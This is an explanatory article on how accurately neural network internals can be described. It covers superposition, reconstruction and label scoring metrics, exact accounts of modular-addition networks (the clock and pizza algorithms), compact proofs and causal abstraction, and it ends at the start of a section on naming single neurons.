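# Human vocabulary and precision in explanations of neural network internals

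## What is being explained, and how is the accuracy of an explanation measured?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. The numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer. The people who build a large network therefore do not know how it arrives at its answers, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by looking inside. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it more closely.

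Some explanations of neural network internals are equations, which can be exact but which few people can read. Others are pictures, short labels such as "French text", or paragraphs of plain English, which anyone can read but which are often partly wrong. This may mean that explanations lose accuracy as they get easier to read. Testing that idea requires defining some terms and deciding what "accurate" means, because researchers use the word for at least three different measurements.

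### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token position. The list typically contains thousands of numbers. A neuron is one number in the list, or the unit that computes it, and it "fires" or "activates" when the number is clearly above zero. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons that researchers treat as a single quantity, such as 0.6 times neuron 12 plus 0.8 times neuron 40.

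Directions matter because networks seem to store a good deal of information along them. In the classic example, a language system assigns each word a list of numbers, and subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king", then adding the list for "woman", gives a result close to the list for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, count this among the evidence that networks represent properties of their input as directions. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, list representations that do not fit this idea and treat it as an approximation that works in some settings.

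The word "feature" also has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and did not firmly commit to any. In most current work on language models, a feature is a direction that a sparse autoencoder has learned and that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

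### Why a neuron rarely means one thing

It is hard to explain a network by naming its neurons one by one, because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) repeats an early example from image recognition, a neuron that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. Brains seem to work in a similar way. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", famous as a sign that one brain cell might stand for one person, also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

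The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, so the properties have to share neurons. This is possible because, although a space with *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network trained to compress five properties of differing importance into two numbers and then recover all five. When the properties were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, gave each its own dimension, and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

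The pentagon arrangement makes the properties interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions lie 72 degrees apart, so a property present at strength 1 also registers at strength 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbour, and at −0.81 on each of the two directions further away. Setting negative numbers to zero removes the −0.81, but the 0.31 remains as noise that the network must tolerate or filter out. The arrangement is worthwhile only when the properties are rare, because rare properties seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. Each of the two neurons helps represent at least four of the five properties, so anyone who tried to name either neuron would find it polysemantic.

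Large language models may do the same, but this is less certain than the idea's popularity suggests. Superposition is the leading explanation for the polysemantic neurons that researchers have observed, but Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

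### From weights to prose

An exact description of every network already exists, namely its weights together with the rules for using them. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer takes the running activation *h*, adds the output of a component called attention, which moves information between token positions, and then adds the output of a second component, the MLP, which computes

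W₂ · σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are weights and σ is a simple fixed function, for example one that sets negative numbers to zero. Anyone with the weights and unlimited patience could work through the sums by hand and get every output right.

The difficulty is reading them. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 that is small by present standards, has 1.5 billion weights. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, observe that complete knowledge of a network's low-level components still leaves its behaviour opaque. They express the problem as a sum of two lengths:

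L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation)

The first term on the right is the length of the explanation. The second is the length of the corrections needed to get from the explanation to what the network computes. Used as an explanation, the weights need no corrections, but they are far too long for a person to take in. The phrase "responds to French" is short, but its list of corrections might be very long. Most explanations that researchers produce fall between these two.

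| Explanation | What a reader gets |
|---|---|
| Weights | Every number in the network |
| Exact decomposition | A mathematical account of the network's parts that reproduces the computation with no error or a bounded one |
| Sparse autoencoder | A few active features from a large dictionary, without names |
| Concept probe | The output of a simple classifier trained to read from activations a concept that a person chose |
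| Label | A short phrase in ordinary language for what a neuron or feature responds to |
| Natural language autoencoder (NLA) | A passage of prose about one activation, written by one language model so that another can turn it back into the activation |

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse-engineering a network into three stages: decomposing it into simpler parts, describing what the parts do, and validating those descriptions. An explanation can lose accuracy during decomposition, if the parts do not add up to the whole network, or during description, if the words do not fit the part.

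Reducing one of the two losses often increases the other. Dividing an activation into neurons loses nothing, since the neurons are the activation, but polysemantic neurons are hard to describe. A sparse autoencoder's few active features never sum exactly to the original activation, but they are meant to be easier to describe. An NLA does not divide the activation into parts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says that "an English description takes the place of the code". This is convenient for the reader, but it combines the two losses, so a poor result does not show which one is responsible.

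### Three kinds of accuracy

Researchers who call an explanation accurate may mean any of the following:

- **Reconstruction accuracy:** how closely the original activation can be recovered from the explanation alone.
- **Descriptive accuracy:** whether the statements in the explanation are true of the thing explained.
- **Causal faithfulness:** whether changing the network as the explanation suggests changes its behaviour as the explanation predicts.

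An invented example shows how much these can differ. A shop uses a small network to answer customers' messages, and its activation at one layer has two numbers. The first is +10 for a message in French and −10 for one in English. The second is +1 if the customer wants a refund and −1 if not. All four combinations are equally common. Later layers use only the second number to determine whether the reply includes a refund form. A customer writing in French asks for a refund, the activation is (10, 1), and the reply includes the form. The shop's owner wants to know why. There are three possible explanations.

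| Explanation | Share of variation recovered | True? | Predicts what a change to the network does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The message is in French." | 99% | Yes | No |
| "The customer wants a refund." | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| "The message is in French and concerns a broken lamp." | 99% | Half of it | No |

One can recover the activation as (10, 0) from "the message is in French", which is nearly right because language accounts for 100 of the 101 units of variance in this layer. Yet switching the first number to −10 does not affect the refund form. The refund explanation is the only one that answers the owner's question, although one can recover almost nothing of the activation from it.

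The broken lamp is a confabulation, a fluent but false statement about the thing being explained. The reconstruction score cannot expose it here because the words "in French" are enough to recover the activation, and adding the lamp does not lower the score. This weakness matters in practice for NLAs because their makers train them to reconstruct activations and then treat good reconstruction as evidence of faithfulness. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes that test and adds a stricter one, which checks each claim in an explanation against the activation.

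None of the three measures assesses whether an explanation is useful to a reader. Barez and colleagues treat this separately as "human interpretability". One of their formulas for it is the rate at which people correctly predict the model's behaviour with the explanation, minus the rate without it.

### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation can also persuade people without being accurate in any of these senses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the program reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this situation.

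Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither people's ratings of an explanation nor improvements in their work can test its faithfulness, meaning whether it matches the model's reasoning. A person who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. To show why better work is not evidence of faithfulness, they imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon do better because they trust the nicer-looking highlights, although the highlights have no connection to how the system reached its answer.

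People can still help measure accuracy. A person can reasonably judge whether a sentence mentions a pet, and a researcher can then compare those judgements with a neuron's real activations. Asking the person whether "pets" sounds like a good label for the neuron would measure the label's plausibility rather than its accuracy.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, for particular tasks or kinds of input, rather than as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation and loses information by definition, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. Six years later, there is still no settled way to measure faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on proxy tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary across tasks and models.

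Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation has to match. Gauderis and colleagues separate behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation yields the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The explanation "It adds the numbers and carries" would predict the answers correctly, but the network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

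### Scoring a reconstruction

The standard score for reconstruction accuracy is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE. Write *h* for an activation, *ĥ* for the version recovered from the explanation, and *h̄* for the average activation over many inputs. Then

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where ‖ ‖² is the squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between two lists. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Guessing the average activation every time scores 0, and a reconstruction worse than that scores below 0. In the shop example the average activation is (0, 0), the typical squared distance from it is 101, and "the message is in French" leaves an error of 1, which gives 1 − 1/101, or about 0.99. Some researchers use other measures. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* scores the angle between *h* and *ĥ*, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

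FVE gives every unit of variation the same weight, whether or not the rest of the network uses it. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) explain in *FACE* why this is a problem. If later layers multiply the activation by a matrix *W*, an error δ in the reconstruction becomes an error *W*δ in the scores that determine the output, so when *W* is large, even a tiny δ can change the answer. For photographs that an image classifier had labelled with 100% accuracy, they replaced the classifier's activations with reconstructions from CRAFT, an earlier method that rebuilds activations from a small set of visual concepts. Accuracy for the class "train" fell to 40%.

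A second score therefore measures the damage directly. Researchers put the reconstruction into the running network in place of the real activation and see how much worse the network predicts. For a language model, the prediction error *L* is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The rise in error is

ΔL = L(with ĥ) − L(with h)

Sharkey and colleagues report this kind of test on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. When reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features replaced the real activations, GPT-4's error matched that of a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

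Papers often convert the rise into a percentage called loss recovery. Barez and colleagues give the formula

loss recovery = (L_reconstructed − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated)

where L_ablated is the error after wiping out the activation, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. This percentage can flatter. Take an original error of 2.0, an error of 2.4 with the reconstruction, and an error of 10.0 with the activation set to zero. Loss recovery is 7.6/8.0, or 95%. But a rise of 0.4 means that the probability given to the correct token has dropped by about a third on (geometric) average, which is a much worse model. Had the researchers used a gentler way of wiping out the activation, with an error of 4.0, the same reconstruction would have scored 80%. The raw rise in error does not depend on that choice, and it is the more informative number.

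### Scoring a label

To label a neuron "pets" is to predict that it fires on inputs that contain a pet and does not fire on others. Two fractions measure the accuracy of this prediction.

precision = (inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron) / (inputs that fit the label)

recall = (inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron) / (inputs that activate the neuron)

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates them with six pictures (a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on the first three.

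| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A label that is too narrow keeps perfect precision but loses recall, while one that is too broad keeps perfect recall but loses precision. People often check a label by looking at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and judging whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, so "animal" passes as easily as "pet". The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only when both precision and recall are high.

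Nobody can check millions of labels by hand, so language models now do most of the scoring. In simulation scoring, a model receives a label and predicts how strongly the neuron or feature will activate on each token in a set of passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection scoring, a model receives a label and whole passages, and judges whether each passage activates the feature. The score is the share of correct judgements. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced detection scoring in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, partly to save money, since simulation costs at least five times as much.

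Another weakness of simulation is how researchers usually choose the test passages. To save effort, they draw half from the passages that activate the neuron most and half at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The label's precision might be 0.50, but five random passages will almost never contain "2001", so the test will almost never catch the mistake.

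They then checked real labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 of the best, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8 out of 1, and found an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50. Within this group, labels with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

Precision and recall measure descriptive accuracy but not whether the network uses the neuron, which Huang and colleagues tested separately. Given the words "The year after 2023 is", a model continues with 2024. The researchers record a neuron's value while the model processes "The year after 2000 is", then substitute it for the neuron's value in the 2023 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, as its label implies, the model should now answer 2001. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. On most tasks, groups of neurons chosen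 by their GPT-4 labels did about as well as groups chosen at random, and the researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. The labels had some descriptive accuracy but almost no causal faithfulness. The tests used GPT-2 XL, an old model whose neurons are awkward to label, so the figures may not carry over to features in newer models.

### When the feature is rare

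Precision depends heavily on how often a feature fires, and most features fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of tokens. Its label picks out 90% of the tokens on which the feature fires, and wrongly picks out 5% of the others. In 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, the counts are these:

| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label picks the token out | 90 | 495 | 585 |
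| Label passes it over | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Now test the label on a balanced set, with 100 tokens that activate the feature and 100 that do not. It gets 90 of the first group right and 95 of the second, for an accuracy of 92.5%. That sounds like a good label. In ordinary text, though, only 90 of the 585 tokens it picks out activate the feature, a precision of about 15%. Both figures are correct. The balanced set makes firing 50 times as common as it really is, and so hides most of the false alarms. In general, for a feature that fires on a share *b* of tokens, with recall *r* and a share *w* of the other tokens wrongly picked out,

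precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·w)

Balanced tests are common. Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing labels using 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples per feature. They also noted that a feature in a sparse autoencoder is active in less than 0.01% of contexts. At that rate, if a label had the same recall and false-alarm rate as the example above, the feature would be active in fewer than one in 500 of the contexts the label picked out.

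Oikarinen and colleagues tested which scores have this flaw. They made correct labels too broad by adding as many randomly chosen wrong inputs as there were right ones, then checked whether each score fell. Balanced accuracy, which averages a label's success on activating and non-activating inputs, fell noticeably for only 54% of the neurons. The drop is small when a feature fires rarely. If a feature fires on 1% of inputs, doubling the number of inputs a perfect label covers cuts its precision from 1 to 0.5 but its balanced accuracy only from 1 to 0.995. The correlation between label and activation fell for more than 99% of neurons when they sampled inputs evenly, but for only 60% when they used the half-top, half-random mixture usual in simulation scoring. Of the 18 scores they examined, five passed both this test and the opposite one, in which labels become too narrow, including F1 and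 correlation on evenly sampled inputs.

A larger sample matters as much as a better formula. For nine in ten of the picks in the worked example to be correct, the share of non-activating tokens wrongly picked would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. A test with only 100 non-activating tokens cannot confirm a rate that low. If a label wrongly picked 1% of such tokens, the test would still show no errors more than a third of the time, but over half of the label's picks in ordinary text would be wrong.

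## What does an exact explanation look like, and can people use it?

The best-known attempt at an exact explanation is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). They trained a small transformer, with one layer and 512 neurons in its MLP, on addition modulo 113. The network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. It saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs during training. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Memorisation alone could not explain this accuracy, so Nanda and colleagues looked in the weights for the method the network was using.

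### Addition on a clock face

The method resembles how people add hours. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 and ends at 1. Each number becomes a point on a circle, and adding means turning through an angle.

Write *P* for the modulus and *w* for 2π*k*/*P*, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. It sets how many times the numbers from 0 to *P* − 1 wind around the circle. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network does the following:

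1. It turns the inputs *a* and *b* into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. It combines these with two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score
   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*)
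4. It repeats this for several frequencies, adds up the scores, and picks the answer with the highest total.

On a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, and 10 + 3 works out like this:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Place 10 on the circle | cos 300°, sin 300° | 0.500, −0.866 |
| Place 3 on the circle | cos 90°, sin 90° | 0, 1 |
| Cosine of the sum | 0.500 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 | 0.866 |
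| Sine of the sum | −0.866 × 0 + 0.500 × 1 | 0.500 |
| Score for 1 o'clock | 0.866 × 0.866 + 0.500 × 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Score for 2 o'clock | 0.866 × 0.500 + 0.500 × 0.866 | 0.866 |
| Score for 7 o'clock | 0.866 × (−0.866) + 0.500 × (−0.500) | −1.000 |

The right answer scores highest, but 2 o'clock and 12 o'clock are close, at 0.866. Adding a second frequency widens the gap. With *k* = 5, each hour is 150 degrees, so 1 o'clock scores 1 again while its two neighbours score −0.866. When the two sets of scores are added, 1 o'clock has a total of 2, and the next highest, 3 and 11 o'clock, have only 1. The problem is worse with 113 numbers on the circle, because on any single frequency the second-highest score is 99.8% of the highest. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

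### How well the account fits the network

Nanda and colleagues tested the account. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. When they erased any one of the five frequencies from the output, the prediction error rose sharply. Erasing everything except those five reduced the error by 70%. They also found ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, that seemed to carry the whole computation. When they removed those ten directions, the network did worse than random guessing.

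This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for most explanations of networks, because the account predicts what happens when someone changes the network. But the account is not strictly exact. It leaves about 5% of the variance in the scores unexplained, and the formula outperforms the network, so it describes a tidier version of the network than the real one.

The explanation also had a gap at step 2, which requires multiplying numbers that depend on *a* by numbers that depend on *b*. The neurons in the MLP do not multiply. Each one adds up its inputs and sets the result to zero if it is negative, a function called ReLU. Nanda and colleagues showed that most of the neurons' outputs match the right products of sines and cosines, but they did not show how the layer computes those products.

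Even so, the explanation was useful. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they could track them through training, and they found that the circular method formed gradually. It started to form after about 1,400 passes and was largely in place by 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. The sudden jump in accuracy came afterwards, as the network discarded what it had memorised. Nobody could have seen this from the answers alone. However, the analysis took a great deal of manual work on a tiny network, and its measures apply only to this task.

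### Clock or pizza?

Zhong and colleagues soon found networks that seemed to add in another way. They trained a version of the transformer with fixed attention, which could not help with multiplication. This version still placed numbers on circles, but then averaged the two points instead of adding the angles.

In the 12-hour example, 10 sits at (0.500, −0.866) and 3 at (0, 1). Their average is (0.250, 0.067), which points at 15 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm, because the average falls inside the circle and the network has to work out which slice it is in. Unlike the clock algorithm, it cannot distinguish between pairs of opposite hours. The average of 10 and 4 is the centre of the circle, and so is the average of 9 and 3, although the answers should be 2 and 12. In general, the pizza score is the clock score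 multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)|, which approaches zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle.

Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference by measuring how much the score for the correct answer varies among pairs the same distance apart, relative to how much it varies overall. A low value means that the score depends mostly on distance, as it should in the pizza algorithm. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. When they cut the fixed-attention network down to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula only 75%.

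Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) cast doubt on this seemingly decisive evidence in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, where they fitted both formulas to the complete output of a supposed pizza network. The clock formula fit better, with an *R*² of 0.98 against 0.86 for the pizza formula. Most neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which compensates where the pizza scores fade. So the network follows the pizza method in its main frequencies but produces clock-like scores overall, and which formula fits better depends on whether the researcher isolates a circle first.

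Yip and colleagues also filled the hole that Nanda and colleagues had left, at least for pizza networks. They showed that the MLP approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ)] · cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

where φ runs once around the circle. Each neuron has its own φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. With enough neurons spread evenly around the circle, the rectangles add up to the right answer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe a similar two-layer network as a majority vote, in which each neuron gives a noisy signal and the even spacing makes the noise cancel.

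More recently, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) questioned whether there were ever two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they re-examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and found that in both networks the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, with over 99% of the variance in two dimensions. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. However, their evidence concerns what enters the neurons, and the output scores can still be clock-like, as Yip and colleagues had found.

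In the same year, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a more general description that covers both clock and pizza. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the sets overlap at the right one. On this view, clock and pizza are two ways of implementing one algorithm, so I see no contradiction between the accounts at this level.

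### Turning an explanation into a proof

The 5% that an explanation leaves out may be harmless, or it may include inputs on which the network fails. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed a way to check, using the explanation to prove that the network is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs.

Their networks read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The explanation is that the network attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. The 151 trained networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

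One can prove this by trying all 16.8 million inputs, which requires no explanation. A compact proof instead relies on the explanation for the parts of the network it covers and assumes the worst case for everything else. If the correct answer still scores highest, the proof counts that input as correct. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, because a bad explanation only lowers the guaranteed accuracy.

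| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The network splits into separate paths, and the order of the numbers hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention depends mainly on the size of each number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | The same | 2 million | 34.9% |

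The first shortcut cuts the work about four-million-fold and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Further shortcuts lose more accuracy for the work they save. Among the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, some of the shortest guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003%, which is useless.

They also counted how much of the network each proof left unexplained, and found that shorter proofs tended to use more understanding of the network. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually better for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a test of mechanistic explanations in general, since they measure accuracy and simplicity together. Compact proofs come close to measuring the two lengths that Gauderis and colleagues add together, the length of the explanation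 and the length of its corrections.

A low guarantee does not necessarily mean that the explanation is false. Deleting the part of the network that makes attention depend on the order of the numbers left average accuracy unchanged at 99.9%, so the explanation could correctly leave it out. It is harder to prove that many unexplained parts are harmless together. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points and each unexplained part can shift the lead by at most 1. Three such parts can't change the answer, but six could remove 6 points in the worst case, so the proof fails even if the shifts always cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why small errors cancel. Yip and colleagues found the same gap. Their integral was off by 3% to 5% when they checked every input, but the best error bound they could prove was 48% to 70%.

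Proofs can still settle disagreements about how a network works. Two earlier teams had studied networks that combine rearrangements of a set of objects, and disagreed about the algorithm the networks use. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, turned both explanations into proofs, along with a new one of their own. For rearrangements of five objects, the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, three times faster than brute force. The earlier explanations yielded no useful guarantee.

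### Splitting the weights themselves

All these explanations took people a long time to find by hand. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to automate the first stage by splitting a network's weights into pieces that each do one job. A small invented example shows the idea. Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs and these weights, which can be written as a sum:

| Original weights | = | Piece 1 | + | Piece 2 |
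|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | | 2, 2 | | 1, −1 |
| 1, 3 | | 2, 2 | | −1, 1 |

If the inputs are (1, 1), piece 1 gives the full output, (4, 4), and piece 2 contributes nothing. If they are (1, −1), piece 2 gives the full output, (2, −2), and piece 1 contributes nothing. A network that received only these two kinds of input would have two separate mechanisms, although each of its four weights belongs to both. Splitting the weights by neuron would also give pieces that add up exactly, but every input would then need both pieces.

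Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) use training to look for such pieces in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each piece should be simple. A follow-up from the same year, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, scales down supposedly unneeded pieces by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. Both papers demonstrate the method on toy networks.

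Gauderis and colleagues describe the general aim as compressive refinement: rearranging a network into simpler parts without changing what it computes. This removes the loss at the decomposition stage, if the pieces add up to the original network. It doesn't help at the description stage, because the pieces of a weight matrix are unlabeled and someone still has to work out what each one does.

### Circles and curves in language models

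Circles appear in large networks as well as toy ones. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two language models with billions of weights, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The models use this circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, which is addition modulo 7. Moving an activation to another position on the circle tended to change the answer accordingly.

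One could describe the same activations with seven features, one for each day. Every label might be accurate, but the list would leave out that Sunday is next to Monday, which the arithmetic depends on. The circle uses only two numbers and includes the order.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe a larger case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku can continue a text whose lines all break at a fixed width. To do so, it must track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives tokens of varying length. The researchers found that the model stores this count as a position along a curve that winds through a few dimensions. A sparse autoencoder splits the curve into a series of features, each active for a certain range of counts. The line width has its own curve, and attention rotates one curve against the other so that they line up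 when the line is nearly full. This comparison looks like a tangle of separate interactions in the list of features alone, but the curves show it as one operation that a reader can draw.

Each account covers one small job in a network that does thousands of others, so neither is exact for the whole model. But in both cases the more mathematical description is also easier to follow, which counts against the idea that a more accurate explanation is always harder to read.

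### Exact does not have to mean alien

The modular addition network suggests the same thing. Nobody taught it trigonometry, yet it uses trigonometric identities that people have known for centuries. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

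Knowing which piece of human mathematics to try can be the harder part. Networks that multiply modulo a prime looked much messier than those that add, because their weights seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that researchers had been using the wrong kind of Fourier analysis. Replacing numbers with their logarithms turns multiplication into addition, and remainders have logarithms too. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. So 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, and their product is 3⁶, which is 1, just as 2 × 4 = 8 leaves a remainder of 1. With the numbers in this order, the network's weights need only a few frequencies, and the method is the same circle used for addition.

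An analyst who had stopped a year earlier could reasonably have called that network's algorithm uninterpretable. Only the vocabulary for describing the network changed in that year. This does not show that every network can be described in known mathematics, and arithmetic is about the most favourable case. Some readable explanations also require mathematical training. The clock is easy to explain to a child, but checking the integral takes some calculus, and following the account of rearrangements takes a course in group theory.

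### Exact does not have to mean unique

The dispute over clocks and pizzas also shows how hard it can be to choose between good explanations. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial scores from each formula and fitted the other formula to them. Each formula explained 81% of the variance in the other's scores, so a fit that good does not show that researchers have found the right algorithm.

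Better measurements can separate these two, but other cases are harder. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively, trained on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute XOR as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods give the same answers through different steps. The researchers found many different parts of a single network that reproduced its behaviour, several interpretations for a single part, and several algorithms that passed tests of causal faithfulness.

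Such tests usually rest on causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm, matches each of its steps to something in the network's activations, and checks that changing the activations has the same effect as changing the steps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the matching can be as complicated as one likes, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They showed this in language models whose weights were still random. The models could not do the task, which was to work out who receives something in a sentence, yet the proposed algorithm passed the test perfectly because the complicated matching did the computation that researchers would have attributed to the network.

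Most researchers allow only linear matchings, in which each step of the algorithm corresponds to a direction or a small set of directions. This makes a perfect score much harder to get by accident, but the restriction relies on the network storing its information linearly. A network that stores it some other way would fail the test even if the proposed algorithm were the right one.

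## How well do names fit single neurons?

Exact explanations like the clock algorithm take a lot of work, and so far they cover only small networks or single small tasks in large ones. Researchers who wanted to explain a whole network usually took the simpler approach of giving each neuron a name.

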